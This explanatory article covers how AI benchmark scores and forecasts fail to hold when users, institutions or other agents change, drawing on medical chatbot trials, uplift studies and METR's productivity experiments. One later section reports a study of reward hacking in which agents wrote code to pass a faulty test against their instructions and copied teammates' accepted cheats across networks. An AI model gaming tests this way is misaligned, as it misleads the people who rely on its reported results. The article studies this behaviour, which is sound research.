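# How stable AI evaluations and forecasts are when social conditions change

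## What an evaluation or forecast assumes about the world around a system

An AI evaluation measures how well a system performs under particular conditions. A developer runs a language model on a fixed set of exam questions; a hospital tries a diagnostic tool with its own doctors for three months; an economist estimates how much a coding assistant speeds up one firm's programmers. People then rely on the result in other conditions, with different users, new rules or a later year. Forecasts of what AI will do to an industry or a country also apply findings from one set of conditions to another, but the two sets differ more. Social scientists call the question of how well results hold in other conditions external validity, and machine learning researchers study much of the same problem as distribution shift. A change in social conditions (the users, institutions, incentives and other agents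 around a deployed system) can make a result wrong even when the system does not change.

### A score is an average over a population

The most common kind of evaluation is the benchmark: a task, a set of test cases with known answers, a scoring rule and usually a public ranking. Write $X$ for what the system receives, $Y$ for the correct answer or the eventual outcome, $f(X)$ for the system's output, and $\ell$ for the loss, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The score on $n$ test cases is the average loss

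$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

Hardly anyone cares about those $n$ cases for their own sake. They stand in for a population with some probability distribution $P(X,Y)$, and the quantity of interest is the expected loss over that population,

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}[\ell(f(X),Y)].$$

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) gives three conditions that together justify the step from the first formula to the second: the test cases are independent of the model (so it wasn't trained on them), they are drawn independently from one distribution, and there are enough of them.

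A claim about deployment concerns a different number, $R_Q(f)$, the same average over the distribution $Q$ that the system meets in use. Adding test cases brings $\hat R(f)$ closer to $R_P(f)$ and does nothing to the gap between $R_P(f)$ and $R_Q(f)$. Anyone who quotes a benchmark score as a prediction about use is therefore assuming something about how $Q$ relates to $P$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of deep learning theory, makes the general point that good performance under a new distribution is possible only given some relation between the observed environments and the new one. (An environment is one setting, period or population, with its own distribution.)

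Sometimes nobody knows $Q$ well enough to state the relation. In open-ended conversation with a chatbot, what a user types next depends on the user's choices, the earlier replies and the interface. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that one can always write down a probability distribution over such inputs, but doing so gives no reason to think future conversations will follow it.

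### Covariate, label and conditional shift

A distribution shift is any difference between $P$ and $Q$. Since a joint distribution factors as $P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$ and also as $P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$, one can sort shifts by which factor moves and which stays put. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines them this way:

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
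| Covariate | $Q(X) \neq P(X)$ | $Q(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid X)$ |
| Label | $Q(Y) \neq P(Y)$ | $Q(X \mid Y) = P(X \mid Y)$ |
| Conditional (or concept) | $Q(Y \mid X) \neq P(Y \mid X)$ | $Q(X) = P(X)$ in the pure case |

Covariate shift occurs when, for example, a clinic starts seeing older patients, but a patient with a given age and symptoms is as likely to have the disease as before. Label shift occurs when the outcome becomes more or less common, but the cases within each class look the same as before. Suppose a fraud detector flags 90% of frauds and 5% of honest transactions. If 1% of transactions are fraudulent, about 15% of its alarms are correct. If fraud rises to 5% and fraudsters behave as before, the detector still flags the same share of each class, but about 49% of its alarms are correct.

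Under conditional shift, the same input is associated with a different outcome. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of predicting which American households receive food stamps. States apply different eligibility rules, so two otherwise identical households in different states can have different outcomes. The names for types of shift are not quite standard. The paper's summary lists any change in $P(X)$ as covariate shift, whatever else changes, so an author's formula is a more reliable guide than the label.

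### A worked example, and what reweighting can repair

Suppose a benefits office uses a system to answer claimants' questions. It is right 90% of the time for group A and 60% of the time for group B, and the test set contains 80% group A and 20% group B. The score is

$$0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 60\% = 84\%.$$

The office then opens the service to a district where the mix is 30/70. The system's accuracy for each group stays the same, but overall accuracy falls to $0.3 \times 90\% + 0.7 \times 60\% = 69\%$. In a different year, the mix stays at 80/20, but new rules for group A make some of the system's answers wrong, and accuracy for A drops to 75%. Overall accuracy falls to $0.8 \times 75\% + 0.2 \times 60\% = 72\%$.

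The office could have predicted the 69% from its old test results and the new mix, without any new test cases. Each old test case from group A gets the weight $0.3/0.8 = 0.375$, each one from group B gets the weight $0.7/0.2 = 3.5$, and the weighted average of the old results is 69%. In general, the correction for covariate shift is to multiply each loss by $Q(X)/P(X)$, and for label shift the ratio is $Q(Y)/P(Y)$.

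Reweighting can make an estimate less precise. If only 200 of the 1,000 test cases came from group B, giving them most of the weight raises the standard error from about 1.1 to about 2.4 percentage points. Reweighting also cannot account for a group with no test cases. The 60% figure is out of date if people in group B in the new district don't resemble those in the test. For evaluations of generative AI, *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a more elaborate correction. It combines ratings from a source population with synthetic ratings from an AI persona, and adjusts for both covariate shift and selection bias, where some kinds of cases are more likely to be rated than others.

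Correctly reweighting the old results will not produce the 72%. The mix has not changed, so the correct weights are all 1 and the old data give 84% again. The drop for group A shows up only in cases with up-to-date correct answers. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) therefore calls conditional shift the hardest kind for any method that learns from data, because no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. A remedy has to include information about the new relation, which may come from newly labelled examples. This limit applies to arbitrary changes, so if the office has the text of the new rules, it can correct the answer key for its old test questions and score the system again without waiting for new ones.

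The overall figure alone does not show which kind of shift occurred, because a 40/60 mix with both groups' accuracy unchanged also gives exactly 72%. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026), which analyses 28 deployment cases in education, healthcare and software engineering, uses the term "distributional concealment" for the general problem that a good average can hide systematic failure for a minority population, for novices or in an unfamiliar setting. Readers can compute the score for any mix if an evaluation publishes both groups' accuracies, but not if it publishes only "84%".

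### Where the changes come from

None of these definitions refers to a cause, but in social settings it helps to separate changes in who uses a system, in the institutions around it, and in people's incentives. Users change when a tool tested on experts reaches beginners. Institutions change when a legislature rewrites an eligibility rule or a hospital alters how it records a diagnosis. Incentives can change even when the people and the formal rules do not. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) describes a patient who learns that "high-risk" patients receive extra follow-up care and exaggerates symptoms at the discharge interview.

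These sources do not correspond one to one with the types of shift. When a hospital closes and its patients go to another, this institutional change alters the mix of inputs at the second hospital. When a rule changes who qualifies for a benefit, it alters the outcome for the same input. To diagnose the shift after a law changes, someone therefore has to work out which factor of the distribution the law affects.

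What anyone can learn about a shift before launch also depends on whether the deployment causes it. Fybish and Susnjak call shifts exogenous if they would have happened anyway and endogenous if the deployment causes them. An ageing population is an exogenous shift. A triage system that changes which patients come to a hospital causes an endogenous covariate shift, since the medical relation between symptoms and conditions stays the same. A model that predicts readmission can cause an endogenous conditional shift. If its high-risk predictions trigger preventive care that works, patients with the same records return less often than before, and the model looks inaccurate because its predictions helped prevent readmissions.

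Records from before the launch may already show the ageing trend. They cannot show the effect of follow-up care that the model has yet to trigger. A hospital that wants to tell the two apart could run the model silently on some wards, where no one sees its output, and compare them with wards where staff act on it. Ageing affects both sets of wards, and the response to the predictions affects mainly one. (If developers retrain the model on the altered records, a feedback loop begins, which has a theory of its own.)

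### External validity and two neighbouring questions

Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, define external validity as the extent to which inferences from a study's sample apply to a broader population or to other target populations. They distinguish generalisability, where the sample comes from the population of interest, from transportability, where it does not. The benefits office generalises when it infers from 1,000 sampled claimants to all claimants in the same district, and transports when it applies the result in the new district. Besides populations, Findley and colleagues list settings, treatments, outcomes, mechanisms and time as dimensions of external validity. An inference that holds when either of two dimensions changes alone may fail when both change. For randomised trials of AI tools, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*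 (2026) concludes that a single study is informative about a specific configuration and should not count as evidence about AI effects in general.

Every forecast faces the problem of change over time. Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, argues that what social scientists study changes so quickly that the decay of old findings is a potentially large source of error. As Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024), in *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, summarise his later argument, external validity requires knowledge of the target, the target of a prediction lies in the future, and nobody knows the future. They reply that all causal inference, including from randomised trials, rests on assumptions, and that the sensible course is to look for acceptable ones. For example, people trust that a light switch will work tomorrow because they understand the mechanism. *Gnostic notes* adds that much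 social change consists of people adapting to incentives, which researchers can study. This seems right as far as it goes, but it leaves the forecaster to defend a list of assumptions about $Q$ that will not cover a pandemic or an unforeseen technology.

An evaluation also depends on construct validity, which is whether the test measures what it is meant to measure. The ImageNet image-recognition contest counted an answer as correct if the true label was among the system's five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka observe that "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" therefore earned full marks for a picture of a miniature schnauzer. This flaw exists even when $Q = P$, so reweighting cannot fix it. Such flaws may be widespread. In a comparison of 56 benchmarks, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) finds that safety benchmarks meant to capture the same concept often rank models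 quite differently.

The other neighbouring question is whether the model itself was updated. If a developer replaces $f$ with $f'$ while the users change as well, the total change in loss splits into two parts:

$$R_Q(f') - R_P(f) = [R_Q(f') - R_Q(f)] + [R_Q(f) - R_P(f)].$$

The first bracket is the effect of the update, and the second is the effect of the change in the world. To measure them separately, evaluators have to run the old version under the new conditions, which they can't do once the provider has withdrawn it.

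### Causal graphs, interventions and hidden confounders

Whether a relationship between variables will hold in other settings depends on what produces it, and researchers usually reason about this with causal models. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. Potential outcomes and structural equations are other ways to express the same kind of claim, and Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, find that the three approaches often give compatible or complementary insights.

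Take a university that predicts students' results from their entrance test scores, an example that Mukundan and colleagues develop. School quality raises test scores and also raises later results directly, so the graph has an arrow from school quality to each of them. If the university has no record of school quality, it is a hidden confounder: an unmeasured variable that influences both the input and the outcome. Suppose results depend on test score $X_1$ and school quality $X_2$ with coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. A regression on test scores alone then has the slope

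$$b_1 = \beta_1 + \beta_2 \,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X_1,X_2)}{\mathrm{Var}(X_1)}.$$

With $\beta_1 = 1$, $\beta_2 = 2$ and a ratio of 0.5, the slope is 2. In a region where test scores are unrelated to school quality, the ratio is 0 and the slope is 1, although neither coefficient has changed. A slope of 2 works well for forecasting in the original region but is twice the correct value in the new one.

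Intervening on a variable means setting it from outside rather than observing the value it happens to take. An intervention need not be a human act; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes it as a suitably exogenous causal process. For example, an applicant's high test score is evidence that they went to a good school. Coaching an applicant to the same score doesn't change the school they went to, so a regression fitted before the coaching will overpredict their performance.

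The benefits office can have the same problem. If it never recorded which group each claimant belongs to, and the right answer to the same question differs between groups A and B, then a change in the mix of groups alters $P(Y \mid X)$ in its pooled data. With the group recorded, this would be a covariate shift that the office could correct for, but without it the change looks like a conditional shift. Reddy and colleagues show that when an unobserved variable influences both $X$ and $Y$ and its distribution changes, covariate, label and conditional shift can all appear at once. The joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ given the hidden variable may still be stable, but that is of little help to someone who can't observe the variable.

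### Robust to what?

A relationship is invariant over a set of environments if it is the same in all of them. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, states this for a chosen subset $S$ of the inputs: the distribution of the outcome $Y^e$ given $X^e_S$ is identical for every environment $e$ in the set. He distinguishes the environments $\mathcal{E}$ that appear in the data from a larger set $\mathcal{F}$ that also includes those still to come. For example, $\mathcal{E}$ might be ten observed countries and $\mathcal{F}$ all countries. Statistical tests can check invariance only over $\mathcal{E}$, so extending it to $\mathcal{F}$ requires an argument. Bühlmann gives one for direct causes: if no environment in $\mathcal{F}$ changes the mechanism that produces $Y$, including its noise, then the relation between $Y$ and its direct causes is invariant over $\mathcal{F}$. The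 proof is trivial, but it is hard to decide whether a given social change leaves the mechanism untouched, though some changes, such as a new eligibility rule, plainly do not.

Calling a system "robust" is likewise incomplete until someone specifies the changes it is robust to. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, say such a claim needs four things: a target that should stay stable, a modifier that varies, a domain of permitted changes to the modifier, and a tolerance. For the benefits office, the target could be overall accuracy, the modifier the share of group A, and the tolerance five points either side of 84%. If the domain is a share between 70% and 90%, accuracy stays between 81% and 87% and the system is robust. If the domain extends down to 30%, accuracy can fall to 69% and the system is not robust. The lowest accuracy over all possible mixes is 60%.

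The choice of target matters as much. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set by the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on it but kept their ranking. The old benchmark was therefore reliable for choosing between two models but not for estimating their error rates. For the benefits office, even robustness over every possible mix would not protect against the new rules for group A, because the domain never included a change of rules.

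## Benchmark scores when the users or other agents change

The benefits office's 84% counts the system's own answers. A claimant still has to describe the problem well enough to get a useful answer, understand the reply and act on it, and the score covers none of that. Write $c$ for a person's full situation, $m(c)$ for what the person types, and $D$ for what they decide after reading the reply. A benchmark that feeds the system complete cases estimates the expected loss on the left, while the loss in use is the one on the right:

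$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(c),\,y)] \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[\ell(D(c,\,f(m(c))),\,y)].$$

Both $m$ and $D$ depend on the user, so a new user population can change the loss in use even if the system and the mix of cases stay the same. Working alongside other AI agents has a similar effect, because their output becomes part of the system's input.

### Medical advice with and without the public

The most detailed evidence about users comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios to treat as their own illness. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama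 3 or Command R+, or to a control group who used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group produced 600 responses.

Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The models' answers included at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action just as often and named a relevant condition more often (47% of cases, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*). Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using a model (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

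The models scored 95% on their own, but people using them scored 34%, so the models' own score was a poor predictor of performance in use. The control group, which worked without the models, scored 47%. A benchmark has no control group, so even one that predicted the 34% perfectly would not have shown that people did better without the models.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, which suggests that users had left out information the models needed. Of 30 sampled conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description, and users added symptoms later in only seven of those. Two GPT-4o users both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

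Users were then poor at telling the correct suggestions from the wrong ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users' final lists were only slightly more accurate, with 38.7% of the conditions correct.

These participants were acting, and they had a full description of the illness. Real patients are under more stress, though they may also try harder, and they have to notice their symptoms and put them into words. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this missing stage the "preformulation gap", since benchmarks start from cases that someone has already put into words. It cites a study of 80 new outpatients in which the doctor's diagnosis from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one in 66 cases. Other people can also influence what reaches the model. In a test of ChatGPT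 Health that the same paper describes, the advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when family or friends played down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7, wide interval 3.7 to 36.6).

### Cheaper substitutes, and newer models

Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted the results of their trial with 1,298 people. First, they scored the models on 236 medical licensing questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while its users' accuracy was below 20%. Second, they replaced the participants with a language model instructed to play a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than people did, and how often they did so in a given scenario was unrelated to how often people did. Their results also varied too little, since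 in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario they got the course of action right in all ten trials or in none. A developer who relied on the simulation would therefore have overestimated how well people do and misjudged which scenarios cause them problems.

The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and newer models have since replaced all three of the ones they tested. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks but leave open whether users will do any better. The other trials answer this only in part:

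- Kopka, Wang and colleagues, in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, found that a language model left laypeople's accuracy unchanged (54.8% before use and 54.2% after), while a good symptom-checker app raised it from 53.2% to 64.5%.
- *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), offered to 5,960 US adults, compared a plain chatbot with agents built to prepare patients for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive, and their users more often felt prepared. The published comparison is between AI tools and concerns preparation, so it gives no estimate of diagnostic accuracy or of the benefit over using no AI.
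- A registered trial listed on the website Syfrah comes closest to repeating the original design, with laypeople using either DeepSeek or a search engine to diagnose common illnesses.

The results for the app and the preparation agents suggest that a system can make up for some of what users leave out by asking the right questions. The 61-point gap applies to the models and interface of 2024 and is not an estimate of the gap for a current model.

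### Splitting the gap into steps

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Bean and colleagues' data in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* to find out where accuracy in naming conditions was lost. They started from the benchmark and made the test more like real use one step at a time.

| What the test consists of | Relevant condition identified | Drop at this step |
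|---|---|---|
| Doctor-written case, single message | 95% | |
| Patient-written query, single message | 83% | 12 points |
| Patient-written queries, several turns | 64% | 19 points |
| Final answers of real users | 34% | 30 points |

Raman and colleagues attribute the 12-point and 19-point drops to task assumptions, which concern whether the benchmark's conversations resemble those in deployment. An evaluator can test these assumptions by comparing the distribution of prompts and responses in the benchmark with that in a sample of conversations from deployment. They attribute the last 30 points to outcome assumptions, which concern what happens beyond the conversation. The benchmark treated the model's answer as the final decision, but in deployment the person decides, so checking this assumption requires data on what people do.

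The size of each step depends on the order in which the changes are made. Suppose the researchers had introduced multi-turn conversation first, while doctors were still writing the queries. With all the symptoms already in the opening message, further turns might have lowered the score by only 4 points (an invented figure). The switch to patient-written queries would then have lowered it by the other 27. As Raman and colleagues note, the two task steps add up to 31 points in either order.

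That total holds only if both task steps come before the outcome step. Real users ended up with 34 correct answers for every 64 conversations in which the model was right, or about 53%. If users had seen the models' replies to the doctor-written cases and kept the same share of correct answers, accuracy would have fallen from 95% to about 50% in that one step. Outcome assumptions would then account for about 45 points and task assumptions for about 16. Nobody has run that experiment, and the calculation ignores users who would have known the answer anyway, but it shows that the "roughly half and half" split depends on the order of the steps. Raman and colleagues present the method as a rough way to rank assumptions and warn that the numbers from a single trial may not generalise.

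A benchmark that used patients' own queries and several turns could remove the task part of the gap. The score would then fall from 95% to 64%, which would be less misleading but leave patients no better off. A benchmark made only of conversations cannot remove the remaining 30 points, because those errors occur after the model has replied. Raman and colleagues recommend behavioural experiments or trials for that part, along with a standard document, the BenchmarkCard, that lists a benchmark's assumptions.

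### Who judges the result

Another outcome assumption is that the measure of success tracks what people actually care about. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in the first half of 2025. Twenty-one community health workers, who have three years of training and are not doctors, saw 660 patients. For each patient the health worker wrote a care plan, received comments on it from a language model and wrote a revised plan. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the two plans without being told which was which. (The physicians compared plans fairly only after a software error was fixed, so their ratings come from the last 491 patients.)

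The physicians who had examined the patients saw little difference between the health workers' original plans and the ones they revised with the tool, although the measures that are easiest to collect made the tool look successful. Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said that the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of encounters. The physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the revised plans had errors only 0.9 percentage points less often, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell from 38% to about 36%. Health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more negative tests for urinary infections and anaemia, and they detected no more disease.

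Abaluck and colleagues also asked academic physicians to review the written notes for 59 of the patients. These reviewers found errors in the revised plans 16 percentage points less often than in the originals. For the same patients, the error rate found by the clinic physicians fell by under 4 points, again statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 16-point figure does not apply to all patients, because the researchers had picked cases where the clinic physicians' ratings were poor or differed sharply between plans. The disagreement between the two groups seems to come mainly from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model prompted more treatment. The data don't show whether the academics better understood the long-term risks or the clinic physicians had a more realistic idea of which treatments would work for the patients they had met. An evaluation based only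 on written notes would have found the larger improvement but not the disagreement.

A forecast that relies on human overseers to catch a model's mistakes, as developers often do, needs evidence that those particular overseers can recognise them. In Kano, the model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and health workers followed about a third of them. The workers were only slightly more likely than chance to choose the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. In Bean and colleagues' study, members of the public using a chatbot filtered its suggestions about as poorly.

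### Users who gained a great deal

Other groups of users have benefited much more. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied whether models help people without biology training answer questions relevant to biological weapons. Their 57 participants worked on eight sets of problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Some could freely use several leading models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while others had only the internet. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers also had scores from experts using the internet on four of the problem sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three of those.

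The study's design has two limitations. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. All the tasks were on paper or on a computer, so the results provide little evidence about whether a novice could carry out the work in a laboratory.

*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026) reports another trial, in which 34 medical students with a model identified the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for 34 students without one. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model got the diagnosis right, and none of the students without it did.

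The gain from a model is the difference between what people achieve with it and without it, and a benchmark measures neither. The British control group already had a good source on common illnesses, the health service's website. English or philosophy graduates searching the web for help with virology have much less to go on, and even medical students seldom see rare diseases. The form of the task probably matters too. Zhang and colleagues gave participants questions that experts had already formulated, so participants didn't have to decide which of their own symptoms to mention. The studies also differ in models, time and payment, so these explanations are plausible but untested.

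In Zhang and colleagues' study, as in Bean and colleagues', the models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. On these tasks, the benchmark score more often overestimated what novices achieved. Before the study, there was reason to suspect that single-question benchmarks understate the danger, because a determined person can converse with several models for hours. The gap between benchmark scores and novices' results could change as people get better at using the models, even if the models stay the same.

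### Other AI agents as the surroundings

Many AI systems now work mostly with other AI systems. An agent here is a language model that can use tools, for example to read files or run code, and takes a series of steps with little human direction. Companies increasingly run teams of agents that build on one another's work.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether such agents pick up reward hacking from their teammates. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests had a wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular test inputs and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could honestly fail the faulty test or report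 it, or cheat by writing code to pass it. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it submitted work. All but three used a single model, gpt-5.6-luna.

Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and no agent had seen another one cheat. The cause was a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, and when he removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did.

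Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Live teammates produced these records, so some of the difference could be because cheating was easier on some problems. Vaid therefore also tested agents with planted records that differed only in the number of accepted cheats. With one accepted cheat in the record instead of none, gpt-5.6-luna's cheating rate rose from 44% to 96%, gpt-4.1's from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

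An accepted cheat could influence an agent by suggesting that cheating is allowed or by supplying a method that works, and the experiments support both explanations. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so apparent permission matters. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the code stayed in the record and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it still cheated, so rejection gave only partial protection.

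The effect of warnings from honest agents also depended on the label. After a teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, and 82% cheated when the record marked it as accepted. A developer who tested the warning only on unlabelled records would have concluded that it worked well.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far one agent's cheating would spread. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. On the first of two problems, cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.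 The agents all ran the same model and did not choose their neighbours, so this gap did not arise from similar agents choosing each other, which often explains such patterns in human networks.

### What a test of one agent can predict

A single-agent test predicted behaviour in a team under limited conditions. With an empty record and no sentence about acceptance, 6% of team agents cheated, close to the 7% for agents working alone. Team size made no difference by itself. On one problem with an empty record, none of the 155 agents in teams of seven cheated, and 2 of the 159 agents in teams of 256 did.

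The test could not predict how an agent would respond to other agents' work. When agents saw no cheat, gpt-4.1 cheated a little less than gpt-5.6-terra (9% against 17%), though with 78 agents in each condition the difference could be chance. When they saw one accepted cheat, gpt-4.1 cheated far more (86% against 58%). The models' ranking stayed the same when the ImageNet test set was rebuilt, but here even the ranking is unreliable. It may not carry over between team settings either, since Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

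In the previous section's terms, the shared record is part of the input $X$, and a single-agent test contains no cases where that record includes a teammate's cheat. Reweighting the old results therefore cannot show how the agent would respond to one. Evaluators can test this by planting such records, as Vaid did. This is much easier than testing the effect of human users, because everything the agent does appears in its transcripts. Raman and colleagues would class this as a task assumption. A better benchmark can therefore measure the response to a teammate's cheat directly, for the kinds of records it includes.

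Predicting the overall rate of cheating also requires knowing how often agents will see an accepted cheat. Using the rates of 94% and 4%, if agents see one in 10% of tasks, the overall rate is

$$0.1 \times 94\% + 0.9 \times 4\% = 13\%,$$

and if they see one in half of tasks, it is 49%. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so his results do not show how often one arises in deployed teams.

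The exposure rate also depends on the agents' behaviour. Suppose each agent sees six others chosen at random. If 5% of agents cheat, about 26% of agents see at least one cheater, and if 20% cheat, about 74% do. A modest rise in cheating can therefore expose most of a network, and an evaluator has to run or simulate the whole group over several rounds to see whether that happens. Even then, the result may hold only for the task tested. When Vaid gave some of the networks a second programming problem, again with a planted cheater, none of the 3,055 submissions from the other agents was a cheat.

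## Measuring AI's effect once people stop working without it

To measure what AI adds to people's work, researchers need to compare people who use it with people who do the same work without it. The British patients and biology novices in the trials above were willing to go without a language model for the length of a study, but people who use AI all day are less willing. Those who still agree may be the ones who gain least from AI, and they may agree only for tasks where it helps little, so the measured effect can shrink even as the real effect grows.

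METR, a research organisation that also tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete, ran into this problem when it tried to repeat an experiment with software developers.

### METR's two experiments

For the first experiment, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had contributed to their projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. The effect is the relative change in average completion time,

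$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI not allowed}]} - 1,$$

so a negative value means that AI saved time. Across 246 tasks between February and June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval +2% to +39%). The developers had forecast a saving of 24%, and afterwards they still believed that AI had saved them 20%.

METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers working on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories (the stores that hold a project's code). AI reduced completion time by 18% (−38% to +9%) for the ten developers who had taken part in the first experiment, and by 4% (−15% to +9%) for the 47 new ones. Both intervals include zero. METR describes the 18% reduction as "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread. The estimate for the original developers had changed from 19% more time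 to 18% less, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that it was "essentially unchanged".

METR considers the second result unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part. Its report lists several other problems, and most of them probably make the saving look too small.

| What happened | Likely error in the estimated time saving |
|---|---|
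| Some developers declined because they did not want to do half their work without AI | Too small, if they gain more than others |
| 30% to 50% of developers held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI | Too small, if AI helps more on those tasks |
| METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour | Too small, because lower pay gives people less reason to put up with working without AI |
| Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI | Too small, if they gave up on the slowest tasks |
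| Some worked on other things while their agents ran | Too small if they counted the waiting time, too large if they left out some of their own work |
| Some produced work of different quality with AI | Too large if the work was worse, too small if it was better |

The first three problems change which developers and tasks the study covers. The coin flip still produces a fair comparison among those that remain, so the estimate can be right for them even if it doesn't apply to other developers and tasks. Unfinished tasks are a bigger problem because they drop out after the coin flip, mostly from the condition without AI. One developer in the second experiment finished none of the tasks assigned to that condition. Suppose that, without AI, eight tasks take 2 hours each and two take 12 hours, an average of 4 hours, and that AI halves all these times. If a developer without AI gives up on the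 two long tasks, the average without AI falls to 2 hours. The average with AI is also 2 hours, so AI appears to save no time. Adjusting for the developers' forecasts of each task's length, as METR does, helps when they could see that a task would be long, but not when it turned out harder than expected.

METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true effect. That conclusion depends on whether people who expect large gains from AI do gain more. The first experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because developers expected a large saving and lost time. The second experiment's data modestly support it. TFD's (2026) reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated that AI saved developers 12% of their time on tasks where they had expected it to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. TFD chose the one-hour threshold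 partly because it gave a larger difference, and reported no uncertainty intervals.

### How withheld tasks change the estimate

Suppose developers have 100 equally long tasks. AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of them and 60% on the other 40, so the true average saving is

$$\frac{60 \times 10\% + 40 \times 60\%}{100} = 30\%.$$

If the developers withhold half of the second kind, the study covers 80 tasks and finds

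$$\frac{60 \times 10\% + 20 \times 60\%}{80} = 22.5\%.$$

Suppose that a year later the tools have improved and save 70% on the second kind of task, and developers therefore withhold three quarters of those tasks. The true average has risen to 34%, but a repeat of the study finds only 19%. Anyone comparing the two studies would conclude that AI had become less useful.

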